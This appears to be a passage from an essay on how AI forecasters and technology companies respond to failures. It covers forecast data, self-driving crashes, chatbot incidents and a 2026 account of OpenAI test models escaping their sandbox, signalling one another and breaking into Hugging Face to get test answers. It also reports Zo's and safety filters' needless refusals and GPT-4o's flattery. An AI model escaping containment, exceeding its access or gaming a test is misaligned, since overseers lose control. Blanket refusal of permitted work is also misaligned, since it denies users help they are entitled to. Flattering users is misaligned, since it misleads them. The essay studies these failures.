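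Schank had learned from a forecast of his own. Around 1974 his colleague Eugene Charniak warned him that he was promising too much, and Schank replied that he could do what he had promised in ten years. He told the panel that he had not done it and might not manage it in fifty. Yet he too had just started a software company. He worried most that large firms such as Exxon and Xerox were setting up AI groups whose members had read a book on the subject but had little training in it.

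Drew McDermott said the unease was common among researchers with more than about four years in the field. Like the loan officers who had handled the last wave of bad debts, they were becoming a smaller share of a growing workforce. They also had little control over what big companies spent. An audience member asked for examples of successful expert systems besides R1. John McDermott named several, but he could not say how regularly companies used the ones outside Digital or how much money those systems saved.

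### Research under other names

The renaming that McDermott had imagined did happen. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *AI By Any Other Name* (2005) recalls that after the boom the best way to kill a product was to put "AI" in its name. Markoff's *Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People* (2005) reported that at the field's low point some computer scientists avoided the term for fear of looking like dreamers.

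Giving AI research a new name could protect a grant without improving anyone's judgment, but researchers also changed their methods. Markoff describes a move from systems built on logic and rules to ones built on probability and statistics, which took AI beyond routine tasks. The history *Between the Booms* argues that artificial intelligence became more interesting once people stopped caring about it. The second winter was therefore followed by both empty relabeling and some real scientific progress, and funders could not have distinguished the two from the titles of grant applications alone.

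### Did the forecast dates move?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. The most common forecasts put it 15 to 25 years ahead. That range is convenient for forecasters because it makes their work sound important but leaves little chance that anyone will prove them wrong during their current careers. Fifteen of the forecasts had already failed, and these also clustered at about 15 to 25 years ahead.

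Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly concluded that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column that recorded what kind of argument each forecaster used, not whether the forecaster was an expert. Good, Moravec and several others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recounted. Forecasts of 10 to 25 years made up 27% of those by AI researchers, 54% of those by people working specifically on general AI, 47% of those by futurists and 13% of the rest. Forecasts still clustered in that range, but less so among ordinary AI researchers than among futurists and people working on general AI.

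Forecasters seem to have become more cautious after the first winter. The research group AI Impacts removed duplicates and other doubtful entries from the database, leaving 65 predictions in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The median forecast is 30 years ahead, and all six forecasts made before 1980 are for less than 30 years ahead. If the early forecasters had been no more optimistic than the later ones, the chance of this would be less than 2%. Forecasts made before and after 2000 look much alike, but there are too few from between 1971 and 1992 to show much about whether the second winter had an effect of its own.

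Even the first shift may reflect differences in who gave forecasts more than a change in what researchers believed. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that Michie's respondents were more pessimistic than the six early forecasters and about as pessimistic as people in modern surveys. People who volunteer public forecasts also tend to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys.

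Armstrong and Sotala thought that recent AI forecasts probably suffered from the same errors as failed ones because the two were similar. AI Impacts found a flaw in this argument. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30, and that AI has not arrived by the end of 2010. By then, all three 10-year forecasts have failed, along with two of the 20-year forecasts and one of the 30-year forecasts. These six failed forecasts have a shorter average timeline than all nine, even though forecasters never changed their habits. A simple comparison between failed forecasts and all forecasts therefore cannot show whether people are repeating old mistakes.

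It looks suspicious when experts keep saying "in about 20 years" for decades, but it need not be irrational. If a breakthrough has a constant chance p of arriving each year, the median wait is

ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p).

With p at 3.4%, that is 20 years, and it is still 20 years after a decade in which nothing happens. This forecaster would have to believe that a decade of research had brought the goal no nearer, which is plausible only if reaching it depends entirely on an unpredictable insight. Armstrong and Sotala's example of such an insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that dates from 1859. They took the problem's age as a hint that a solution was not imminent. They also noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when major problems will be solved.

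### Neural networks out of favour

The perceptron's critics were right about single-layer networks, but the field drew a much broader lesson. Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that the approach was already in trouble before Minsky and Papert's book came out. Two of the three main American groups had moved on to other work, and Rosenblatt could not raise money for a large project. He kept building Tobermory, a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak, until he died in a boating accident in 1971. A colleague recalled that his grants had disappeared.

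Rosenblatt's collaborator David Block protested in a review that the book treated a "temporary handhold" as the finished structure, but few people listened. Most researchers took the book to show that neural networks in general were a dead end, although it offered only an opinion about networks with several layers. DARPA funded the rival approach of programming computers to manipulate symbols according to rules, and supporters of that approach could point to the lack of a serious alternative.

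In the 1970s, Paul Werbos developed a solution to the training problem, similar to what researchers now call back-propagation. The method works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much each connection contributed, then adjusts the weights. Olazaran reports that Werbos met considerable resistance to the idea of using it on neural networks. The method caught on only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams developed their own version in 1986. By then, neural networks had been out of favour for almost 20 years, and a solution to the main technical objection had existed for about half that time.

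Olazaran's approach inclines him to blame the social side of the dispute. He holds that technical superiority can never explain how a scientific controversy ends, because the controversy is what decides which side counts as superior. In a 1996 article Olazaran argues that the official verdict on neural networks came from the need to establish the symbolic approach as legitimate. Papert, who was hardly neutral either, made fun of the standard history as a fairy tale about two sister sciences in an essay published on The Daily Papert, *One AI or Many?*

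The weakness of early computers is a better defence of the sceptics. Marshall Yovits, who had helped fund Rosenblatt through the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a large perceptron would have been pointless before modern chips. In the comments on the online history *The Perceptron Controversy*, one reader estimated that special hardware from the 1960s could have updated 10,000 weights 10,000 times a second, enough to train a well-known backgammon program of the 1990s in two or three days. A computer engineer replied that such hardware would have been very expensive, and that ordinary programs did more useful work with much less memory. Nobody built the machine, so the estimate is rough, but small experiments seem to have been feasible.

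It was therefore reasonable to put little money into neural networks in 1970, but less reasonable to resist a promising training method several years later. The caution was also self-reinforcing, because researchers who stopped training networks had few chances to see them improve, just as doctors who stopped prescribing warfarin had fewer chances to see it work.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had a similar experience as a critic of AI. In 1965 he published a critique that the field hardly answered and often misrepresented. Muehlhauser, who expected to find it weak, judged it largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes it among five case studies. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the techniques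 of his day. A reader who took him literally would have been right about the 1970s but badly wrong about later decades.

### Milestones that came early

By the 2000s, pessimism had become habitual outside neural networks too. In October 2005 five robot cars finished a 132-mile course through the Nevada desert, and the winner, Stanford's Stanley, took just under seven hours. In an interview reproduced in *Behind Artificial Intelligence* (Usher, 2005), Moravec said that decades of disappointing experiments had convinced many informed observers that the problems would stay unsolved for decades more, but that "now everyone knows differently."

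AI researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted when AI would reach a long list of specific milestones, which allows a more systematic check. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later compared their predictions with what had happened. The table gives some of the results.

| Milestone | Forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2022 |
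| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2022 |
| Sort much longer lists than those used in training | 2021 | 2022 |
| Beat the best human players of Angry Birds | 2020 | Not by the time of the comparison |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | Not by the time of the comparison |

Researchers were four or five years too pessimistic about several tasks that involved language or code, and too optimistic about a video game and laundry. Some of these dates depend on judgment, since people can disagree about what counts as a good answer. But the researchers erred in both directions, so their problem was partly that they could not tell which tasks would be hard.

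Progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, even though the models had already begun to improve quickly, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. The evidence from forecasting contests is less one-sided. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts from the website Metaculus on 111 questions about AI, looking from six months to more than six years ahead. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. A July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions had found only weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards expecting progress too soon. That analysis came before the surprises of the next two years, but it suggests that not all forecasters shared the caution that followed the AI winters.

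### How forecasts changed after the surprises

Researchers brought their dates forward quickly. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at all tasks by 2059. A year later the date was 2047, according to the explainer *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* The expected wait had fallen from 37 years to 24. This roughly returned the forecast to the range in AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions*, which had found that a run of earlier surveys mostly gave dates between 2040 and 2050.

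The same 2023 survey asked when AI would outperform humans at all occupations, and the answer was 2116, 69 years later than the 2047 given for all tasks. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Treating them as answers to one question gives a combined median of 2073. The wording of the question therefore affected the forecasts much more than a year of startling progress did. Researchers had reacted to the evidence, but many still seem to have had no settled view to update.

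One forecaster changed his mind earlier and by much more. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, reconstructs the views of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, which implies a median of about 2070. In early 2020 he raised the chance to 40%, which implies a median of about 2050. By November 2020, after OpenAI had released its language model GPT-3, his median was 2030. The first two medians are rough inferences from a single probability, but his forecasts clearly moved earlier. Because 2030 is still four years away, nobody can yet say whether he corrected an error or overshot.

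### Did hype return, or did caution last too long?

Sceptics can read the shorter forecasts as a return of the old hype. The 24-year wait forecast in the 2023 survey falls within the range where many earlier forecasts clustered. Companies again have products to sell, and most people now in the field are too young to have worked through the crash of 1987. The founders made forecasts about timing, so their admirers would have a weak defence if they replied, like the political experts in Tetlock's study, that only the timing was off. A funder who believed the founders in 1960 would have waited decades.

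Others think the lesson of the winters lasted too long. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews writes that he once thought several people staking their careers on AI were making a bad bet. He now says the bet succeeded beyond what he could have imagined, and asks what he should learn from his mistake. He does not conclude that he should have adopted all their views about AI's dangers. His examples are people whose bet turned out well, and someone who made the same bet on expert systems in 1984 would probably have lost.

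Both readings can be right, because they concern different claims. Companies oversold expert systems in the 1980s while researchers published almost nothing about human-level AI, and neural networks were underrated early in that decade. The evidence that caution lasted too long is strongest for neural networks and language, where researchers rejected a workable method and then predicted dates that were years too late. The evidence is much weaker for physical tasks. If the researchers surveyed in 2016 had made every predicted date four years earlier, they would have been almost exactly right about writing Python and even further off about folding laundry.

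## Technology companies after self-driving and chatbot failures

A company can withdraw a bad product within hours, whereas a published forecast stays on the record. How the company relaunches the product is a better test of whether it has learned than the withdrawal, and by then rivals may have taken its customers. Self-driving cars are fairly well documented, because federal investigators reconstruct some crashes and California requires companies to report collisions and miles driven. For chatbots, outsiders mostly have to rely on company announcements.

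### Uber and the death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second to avoid needless hard stops. The employee in the driver's seat, whose job was to take over, had looked down for about five of the last six seconds.

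Uber had weakened its own safeguards. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It also switched off Volvo's automatic braking whenever its own software was driving. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, which was too little driving to be strong evidence of safety, though it may have looked like enough. Even if each trip had been 20 miles long, the total would be only a million miles, and Americans drive nearly 90 million miles for every road death.

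In an earlier crash, in March 2017, a driver turning left hit an Uber test car in Tempe and flipped it onto its side, and Uber resumed testing only two days later, according to Fortune (2018). The short pause may have been reasonable, since the other car had hit Uber's.

After Herzberg's death, Uber stopped testing on all public roads on 19 March 2018. Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test a week later. By late May, Uber had permanently ended testing in Arizona but was already preparing to resume elsewhere, as reported in Fortune's *Uber Plans to Resume Testing Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh After Deadly Crash* (2018). It resumed on 20 December, after nine months, with many changes.

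| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | One person | Two people |
| Top testing speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Response to an emergency | One-second delay | Brakes without the delay |
| People outside crosswalks | Not expected to cross | May be about to cross |
| Volvo's automatic braking | Off | On |
| Safety department | None | Separate from the developers |

Some of these changes, such as the lower speed, only made Uber more cautious. Others improved how the software identified and responded to hazards. Uber reran the crash in a simulation with its September 2018 software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber also told investigators that removing the delay had not caused more false alarms. That suggests recalibration, because caution alone would have made the car brake unnecessarily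 more often. But Uber ran both checks itself, and in late 2019 it was still testing only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters. A car that brakes well there at 25 mph might do worse in faster, busier traffic.

Uber was still adding to its safety commitments more than two years after the crash. *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) reports that the company promised in August 2020 to publish more safety information. That December, Uber agreed to sell the self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, so nobody can tell whether it would have stayed careful once it had paying passengers.

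### Rivals after the Uber crash

Nvidia and Toyota also suspended tests, and a Hyundai executive said his company would move more cautiously, The Drive reported. Boston asked the start-up nuTonomy to stop testing. The company resumed about a week later, according to CleanTechnica's *NuTonomy Restarts Self-Driving Vehicle Testing In Boston Following Pause* (2018). Most carmakers continued testing, according to the headline of Quartz's *Despite Uber's fatality, most carmakers are carrying on with self-driving tests*. Waymo, Google's sister company, was already giving rides to the public in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe.

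CleanTechnica wrote that a long pause would have made little sense for nuTonomy, whose testing was much more conservative than Uber's. A company whose car would have braked for Herzberg had less to learn from her death, but in 2018 outsiders could not easily check which cars would have braked. In November 2019, the NTSB told the Senate that Uber had improved but that the agency remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other developers.

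The more lasting change among rivals was that they delayed their launches. By October 2019 several companies, including General Motors, had postponed the commercial launch of cars without steering wheels, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Board Wants to Learn Cause of Fatal Uber Autonomous Car* (2019). They may have become more careful, or they may have found the engineering harder than expected.

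Claims Journal's *Fatal Self-Driving Uber Crash Prompts Call for Tighter Oversight* (2019), a report on the NTSB's hearing, includes the remark that "anybody's crash is everybody's crash." American nuclear operators had reached the same conclusion after Three Mile Island and set up INPO to inspect one another's plants. Self-driving companies, which hoped to compete for the same passengers, did not create an equivalent body.

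### Cruise and the cost of stopping

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a majority-owned GM subsidiary. The taxi hit her too. Cruise acknowledged that the taxi then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise made things worse by not telling regulators everything about the dragging. California withdrew its permit before the end of the month, according to Fortune (2024), and Cruise then halted its fleet nationwide. A law firm hired by Cruise and GM blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" mentality but found no deliberate deception, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise accepted the findings, and GM hoped that admitting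 fault would help Cruise get back on the road, according to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning* (2024). Cruise later agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for what a headline in 6abc's *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle* (2024) calls lying about the dragging.

In 2024 Cruise resumed some testing in Arizona and Texas with people behind the wheel, but it never reopened its driverless taxi service. GM stopped funding the service on 10 December 2024, 14 months after the collision. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand, and Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* notes that it also mentioned growing competition. Cruise was also losing money, so GM might have closed it even without the collision.

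Competition had also helped to bring Cruise onto the road. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains Cruise's 2022 launch in California as a response to Waymo's apparent lead, though this is an interpretation of incident reports, not evidence from inside Cruise. Uber had no robotaxi customers to lose when it paused its self-driving cars for nine months in 2018. By 2023, a company that stopped was giving up riders and experience to a rival that was still driving.

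Waymo has since grown quickly. It served 14 cities by early September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it opened its service to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*) and began adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in Nashville, Orlando and parts of California (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

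Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger, so the number of rides understates how often other people encounter them. This growth shows that Cruise's failure did not stop the industry for long, but it is not evidence that Waymo became careless, since a company can also expand because its cars have become safer.

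### Seventeen events in the incident data

Abraham and colleagues looked for the effects of 17 events, including fatal crashes, new regulations and company pauses, in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports. The database held 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. They compared the reported incidents in the six months before and after each event. None of the changes was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests, and the changes showed no clear direction.

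| Expected result | Incidents fell | Little change | Incidents rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer incidents (8 events) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| More incidents (9 events) | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Abraham and colleagues regard the null result as informative, arguing that companies respond so quickly to a fatal crash that the following six months contain both the shock and the response. This fits Uber's case, since it stopped testing the day after the crash. But their method cannot separate the shock from the response. They treat Herzberg's death and Uber's pause as different events, but both get the same estimated effect, a small drop, because they fell in the same month. The test could also have missed a substantial change, because 57% of months had no incidents and no month had more than four.

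News reports also follow public attention more than danger. When Cruise stopped its cars in October 2023, reported incidents rose because journalists were covering the story, while Cruise's collisions in California's official records fell almost to zero. From 2019 to early 2025, the monthly number of incidents in the database had almost no correlation with the number of collisions companies were required to report to the state (0.12, where 1 is a perfect match).

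The more useful part of the work compares self-driving cars with deepfakes, which are fake but realistic images, video or audio of real people. A few companies run self-driving fleets under government permits, so a regulator knows which company to contact and can order the cars off the road. People had copied deepfake software thousands of times before any authority could act, and nobody can withdraw those copies. After adjusting for publicity and the spread of the software, Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of their data.

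The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two technologies that differ in many other ways. A chatbot that runs on its developer's computers is like a fleet in that the company can change it for every user at once.

### From Tay to Bing

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and anti-Semitic messages, partly because users had goaded it, and Microsoft took it down. A vice-president published a blog post about learning from the episode. In *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), Richards, Benn and Zilka included the post among the only five official responses they found in the AI Incident Database, and they judged all five superficial. The companies promised to learn and improve but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently. The Tay post also called Twitter the "logical place" to reach a huge number of users,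 which Richards and colleagues interpreted as a way to get the public to accept more experiments of this kind.

Zo, Microsoft's next English-language chatbot after Tay, appeared in December 2016 and refused to discuss politics or religion. When the journalist Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin tested it in 2018, it also shut down harmless conversations in which she mentioned being Muslim. Zo avoided repeating Tay's failure by blocking whole subjects, but it couldn't tell an insult from an innocent remark. Microsoft had been chastened, by the definition used here.

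In January 2023 the *Washington Post* reported that debacles like Tay had made big technology companies nervous about releasing chatbots. Google had kept its own chatbot, LaMDA, from the general public. OpenAI, which had less of a reputation to lose, released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success suddenly put more cautious companies at risk of falling behind. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft launched one in its search engine Bing the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had forced Google to respond.

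Bing's chatbot soon threatened some users, and it told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft had filtered out much of the kind of hate speech that ruined Tay, but it had not fully anticipated how the new chatbot would behave in long conversations. NASA made a similar mistake after Challenger, when it watched the boosters closely and paid too little attention to the foam. Microsoft also had an early warning in November 2022, when a user in India complained about hostile replies from a test version.

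Microsoft kept the chatbot online but on 17 February limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day. It raised the limits to six and 60 four days later, and to 30 and 300 by June.

A company that relaxes a restriction after four days may still remember why it imposed it. A popular chatbot has more conversations in a day than a space shuttle has flights in its lifetime, so engineers can gather evidence quickly. But Microsoft did not publish how often the chatbot turned hostile before and after the change, so outsiders could not tell whether the evidence justified the higher limits.

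Competition seems to explain Bing's launch better than forgetting does. Microsoft's staff knew about Tay, and the company had set up an office for responsible AI in 2019. But according to the *New York Times*, a Microsoft executive wrote in an internal email that it would be a fatal error to worry then about problems the company could fix later. Rating agencies faced a similar choice after 2008, when the strict ones lost business to others.

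Google also rushed its chatbot, Bard, which made a factual error about a space telescope in a promotional video. After the error, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value as its shares fell by up to 9% in a day. Google then announced a programme of outside testing, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026). It still opened Bard to the public in March, six weeks after announcing the chatbot.

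### OpenAI's flattering model

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively and sometimes praised plainly bad or dangerous ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's explanation was unusually specific. In training, it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its test scores were good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for flattery and decided to release the model. Afterwards it promised to test for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its scores were good.

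Some evidence suggests that OpenAI kept part of this promise. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on a test designed to provoke them. OpenAI took this measurement itself, but it did measure the fault that had caused the trouble, and a model that only refused more questions would not meet the same need.

Then many users complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they missed GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed. Within days, OpenAI restored the older model for paying customers, and it also made GPT-5 warmer. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would relax ChatGPT restrictions it had imposed out of concern for users' mental health, because it now had better ways to deal with the serious risks. The *New York Times* reported that in the same month the head of ChatGPT told staff that competitive pressure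 was intense and that the safer version was not connecting with users. The pressure to loosen therefore came partly from rivals and partly from customers who had liked the behavior OpenAI was trying to correct.

When OpenAI withdrew the April update, it also returned users to a model that had its own problems. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him and at times discouraged him from telling his family. He died two weeks before the update, so the lawsuit concerned earlier versions. OpenAI has acknowledged that its model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependence, and it promised better protection for teenagers.

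### How often companies report a lasting change

Two studies of incident databases show that outsiders usually learn little about what companies change. Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents and found that editors had tagged a response in only 48 of them, or 5%. Those 48 incidents had 163 reports tagged as responses, but only five, all official responses, met the database's own definition. Most of the others recorded reactions from victims, politicians and other outsiders, or comments that a journalist or regulator had obtained from the company. Editors began tagging responses only in 2023, so the true share of incidents with a response is probably higher.

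Richards and colleagues also found that organisations do not always respond, even when it is clear who was responsible. The same organisation had built and deployed the AI system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. They counted public statements, whereas Uber and Cruise responded by taking their cars off the road, so the finding only seems to contradict the idea that identifiable operators respond faster. They also found that large technology companies engaged seriously when a regulator had authority over the harm, and otherwise offered users little. A company's response may therefore depend more on whether somebody has the power to stop it than on whether the public can name it.

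Popchanovska and colleagues used a much larger set of 9,705 entries from three databases. They used a language model to read one news article for each entry and list what anyone had done in response. It found no response in 29% of cases. Among the rest, investigations were the most common response, and between 20% and 25% of entries in each database included some restriction on the system or its use. Explicit denials were rare, at 3 to 4%, but companies that stay silent seldom make the news.

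Neither study shows how often companies changed their behaviour permanently. Popchanovska and colleagues usually relied on the first article linked to an incident, which is unlikely to describe what the company was doing a year later. They also counted announced plans, not just completed actions. When they traced five kinds of failure in more detail, they found few lasting changes. They found no reported long-term change at any organisation in the incidents where lawyers had cited court cases invented by AI. The technology news site CNET corrected more than half of its AI-written stories and told staff in January 2023 that it would stop using the tool, but by February it was reportedly preparing to use it again.

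Even when a company carries out its response, the response may not reduce harm. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice 40 times in ten million conversations. The company adds a warning, bad publicity drives users away, and the next month the chatbot gives dangerous advice 20 times in four million conversations. The number of incidents has halved, but the rate has risen from four to five per million conversations. Popchanovska and colleagues therefore do not claim that any of the responses worked, and they suggest that later research link responses to whether similar incidents recur.

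### Companies that learned and companies that left

Cruise's collisions fell almost to zero after October 2023 because its cars were off the road. This protected pedestrians, but the drop doesn't show whether Cruise's engineers had become better at judging when a car was safe. Closing a product is the most cautious response to a failure, but it also means the company stops producing the data that could show whether it had learned.

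An industry can become safer when its less careful companies close, even if no company learns anything. Suppose one operator has two serious crashes per million miles and another has one, and each drives half the miles. If the first closes and the second takes over its customers, the industry's rate falls from 1.5 to 1, although neither operator has changed. The improvement would last only until an equally careless company entered the market. The industry can also become more dangerous, if the more careful company closes and its rival carries on.

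Uber is the best evidence of learning, because its engineers corrected the errors that had killed Herzberg and kept testing for two years. OpenAI's later work on flattery is weaker evidence, because the company measured the improvement itself and then came under pressure to make the model more agreeable again. Microsoft learned to prevent another Tay but was not ready for the problems with its Bing chatbot. When a company closes or sells a product, its staff may apply what they learned elsewhere. Aurora took on many of Uber's engineers, and GM moved Cruise's technical staff to driver-assistance systems for ordinary cars. Those engineers could bring better software with them, but Cruise's worst mistake was withholding information from regulators, which was mainly a lesson for its managers.

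## AI developers after the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI could undo the update that made GPT-4o flatter users by withdrawing it, but this failure involved no product or customers. To prevent a repeat, the company had to change how it did its own research, and outsiders mostly have to rely on its own account of what changed.

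### The intrusion and the warnings before it

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. An autonomous AI system had carried out thousands of actions on the company's servers over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and did not yet know whose AI was responsible.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. It had been measuring how well they could attack computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet, but they found a previously unknown software flaw that let them reach it. They then took answers to the test from Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and OpenAI's evidence suggested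 that they were only trying to solve the test. AP's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026) reported that some critics thought the outcome should have surprised nobody, since OpenAI had chosen to turn off safeguards.

OpenAI acknowledged in a technical report on 26 August that it had missed several warnings. In late May one of its teams noticed AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) leaving messages for each other on an internal server and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alarm went off, and staff traced it to a security test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of the server. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the routes the agents had used and resumed security tests on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again. The agents broke into Hugging Face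 between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI first noticed suspicious activity on 19 July.

The staff who dealt with each problem seem to have treated it as a fault to repair. NASA's engineers did the same with damaged O-rings, although they had years to get used to the damage and OpenAI had about six weeks. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to act sooner, and says that the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages between agents.

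### Reactions in the first week

Several experts called the intrusion a warning shot. They included Nate Soares, who directs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants AI companies to stop making their models smarter, and Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for AI developers, called it a wake-up call, as Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*.

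Others were less worried. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told AP that the abilities that help models attack also help them defend, and that OpenAI's investors take stories about dangerous models to mean that the models are powerful. Jake Williams, a security researcher, suspected an ordinary failure of control in OpenAI's testing lab.

These reactions are poor evidence that anyone changed their mind. Soares and Bengio had been warning of such dangers for years, and Thickstun could fit the intrusion into his account of how OpenAI raises money. The political experts in Tetlock's study also fit surprises into theories they already held.

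*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing "a significant security incident". A few days later the company called it an important moment for AI safety, but its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way, Fortune (2026) reported. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

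When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Microsoft's chatbot Zo had a similar fault when it refused innocent conversations about religion. Hugging Face analysed the attack with a Chinese model on its own computers instead, and Delangue argued from this experience that defenders need models without such restrictions.

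In Washington, the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was briefed and monitored the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Senator Mark Warner said the intrusion showed why government agencies should test models before release, as he had already proposed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, doubted that the intrusion alone would lead to regulation. He thought it might do so together with the alarm among officials only months earlier, when Anthropic's Mythos model found weaknesses in widely used software.

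### Anthropic checks its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. It started on 23 July, stopped all such tests the same day, and found three incidents in which its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time it published the report had noticed the intrusion.

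The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched, or about one in 23,500. Before that search, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its records. If staff had read one run in a hundred at random, they would have had about a 6% chance of reading any of the six. If they had missed all six, all 141,006 runs would have looked uneventful. A long record without apparent failures entitles an expert to keep a low estimate of risk only if someone would have noticed a failure.

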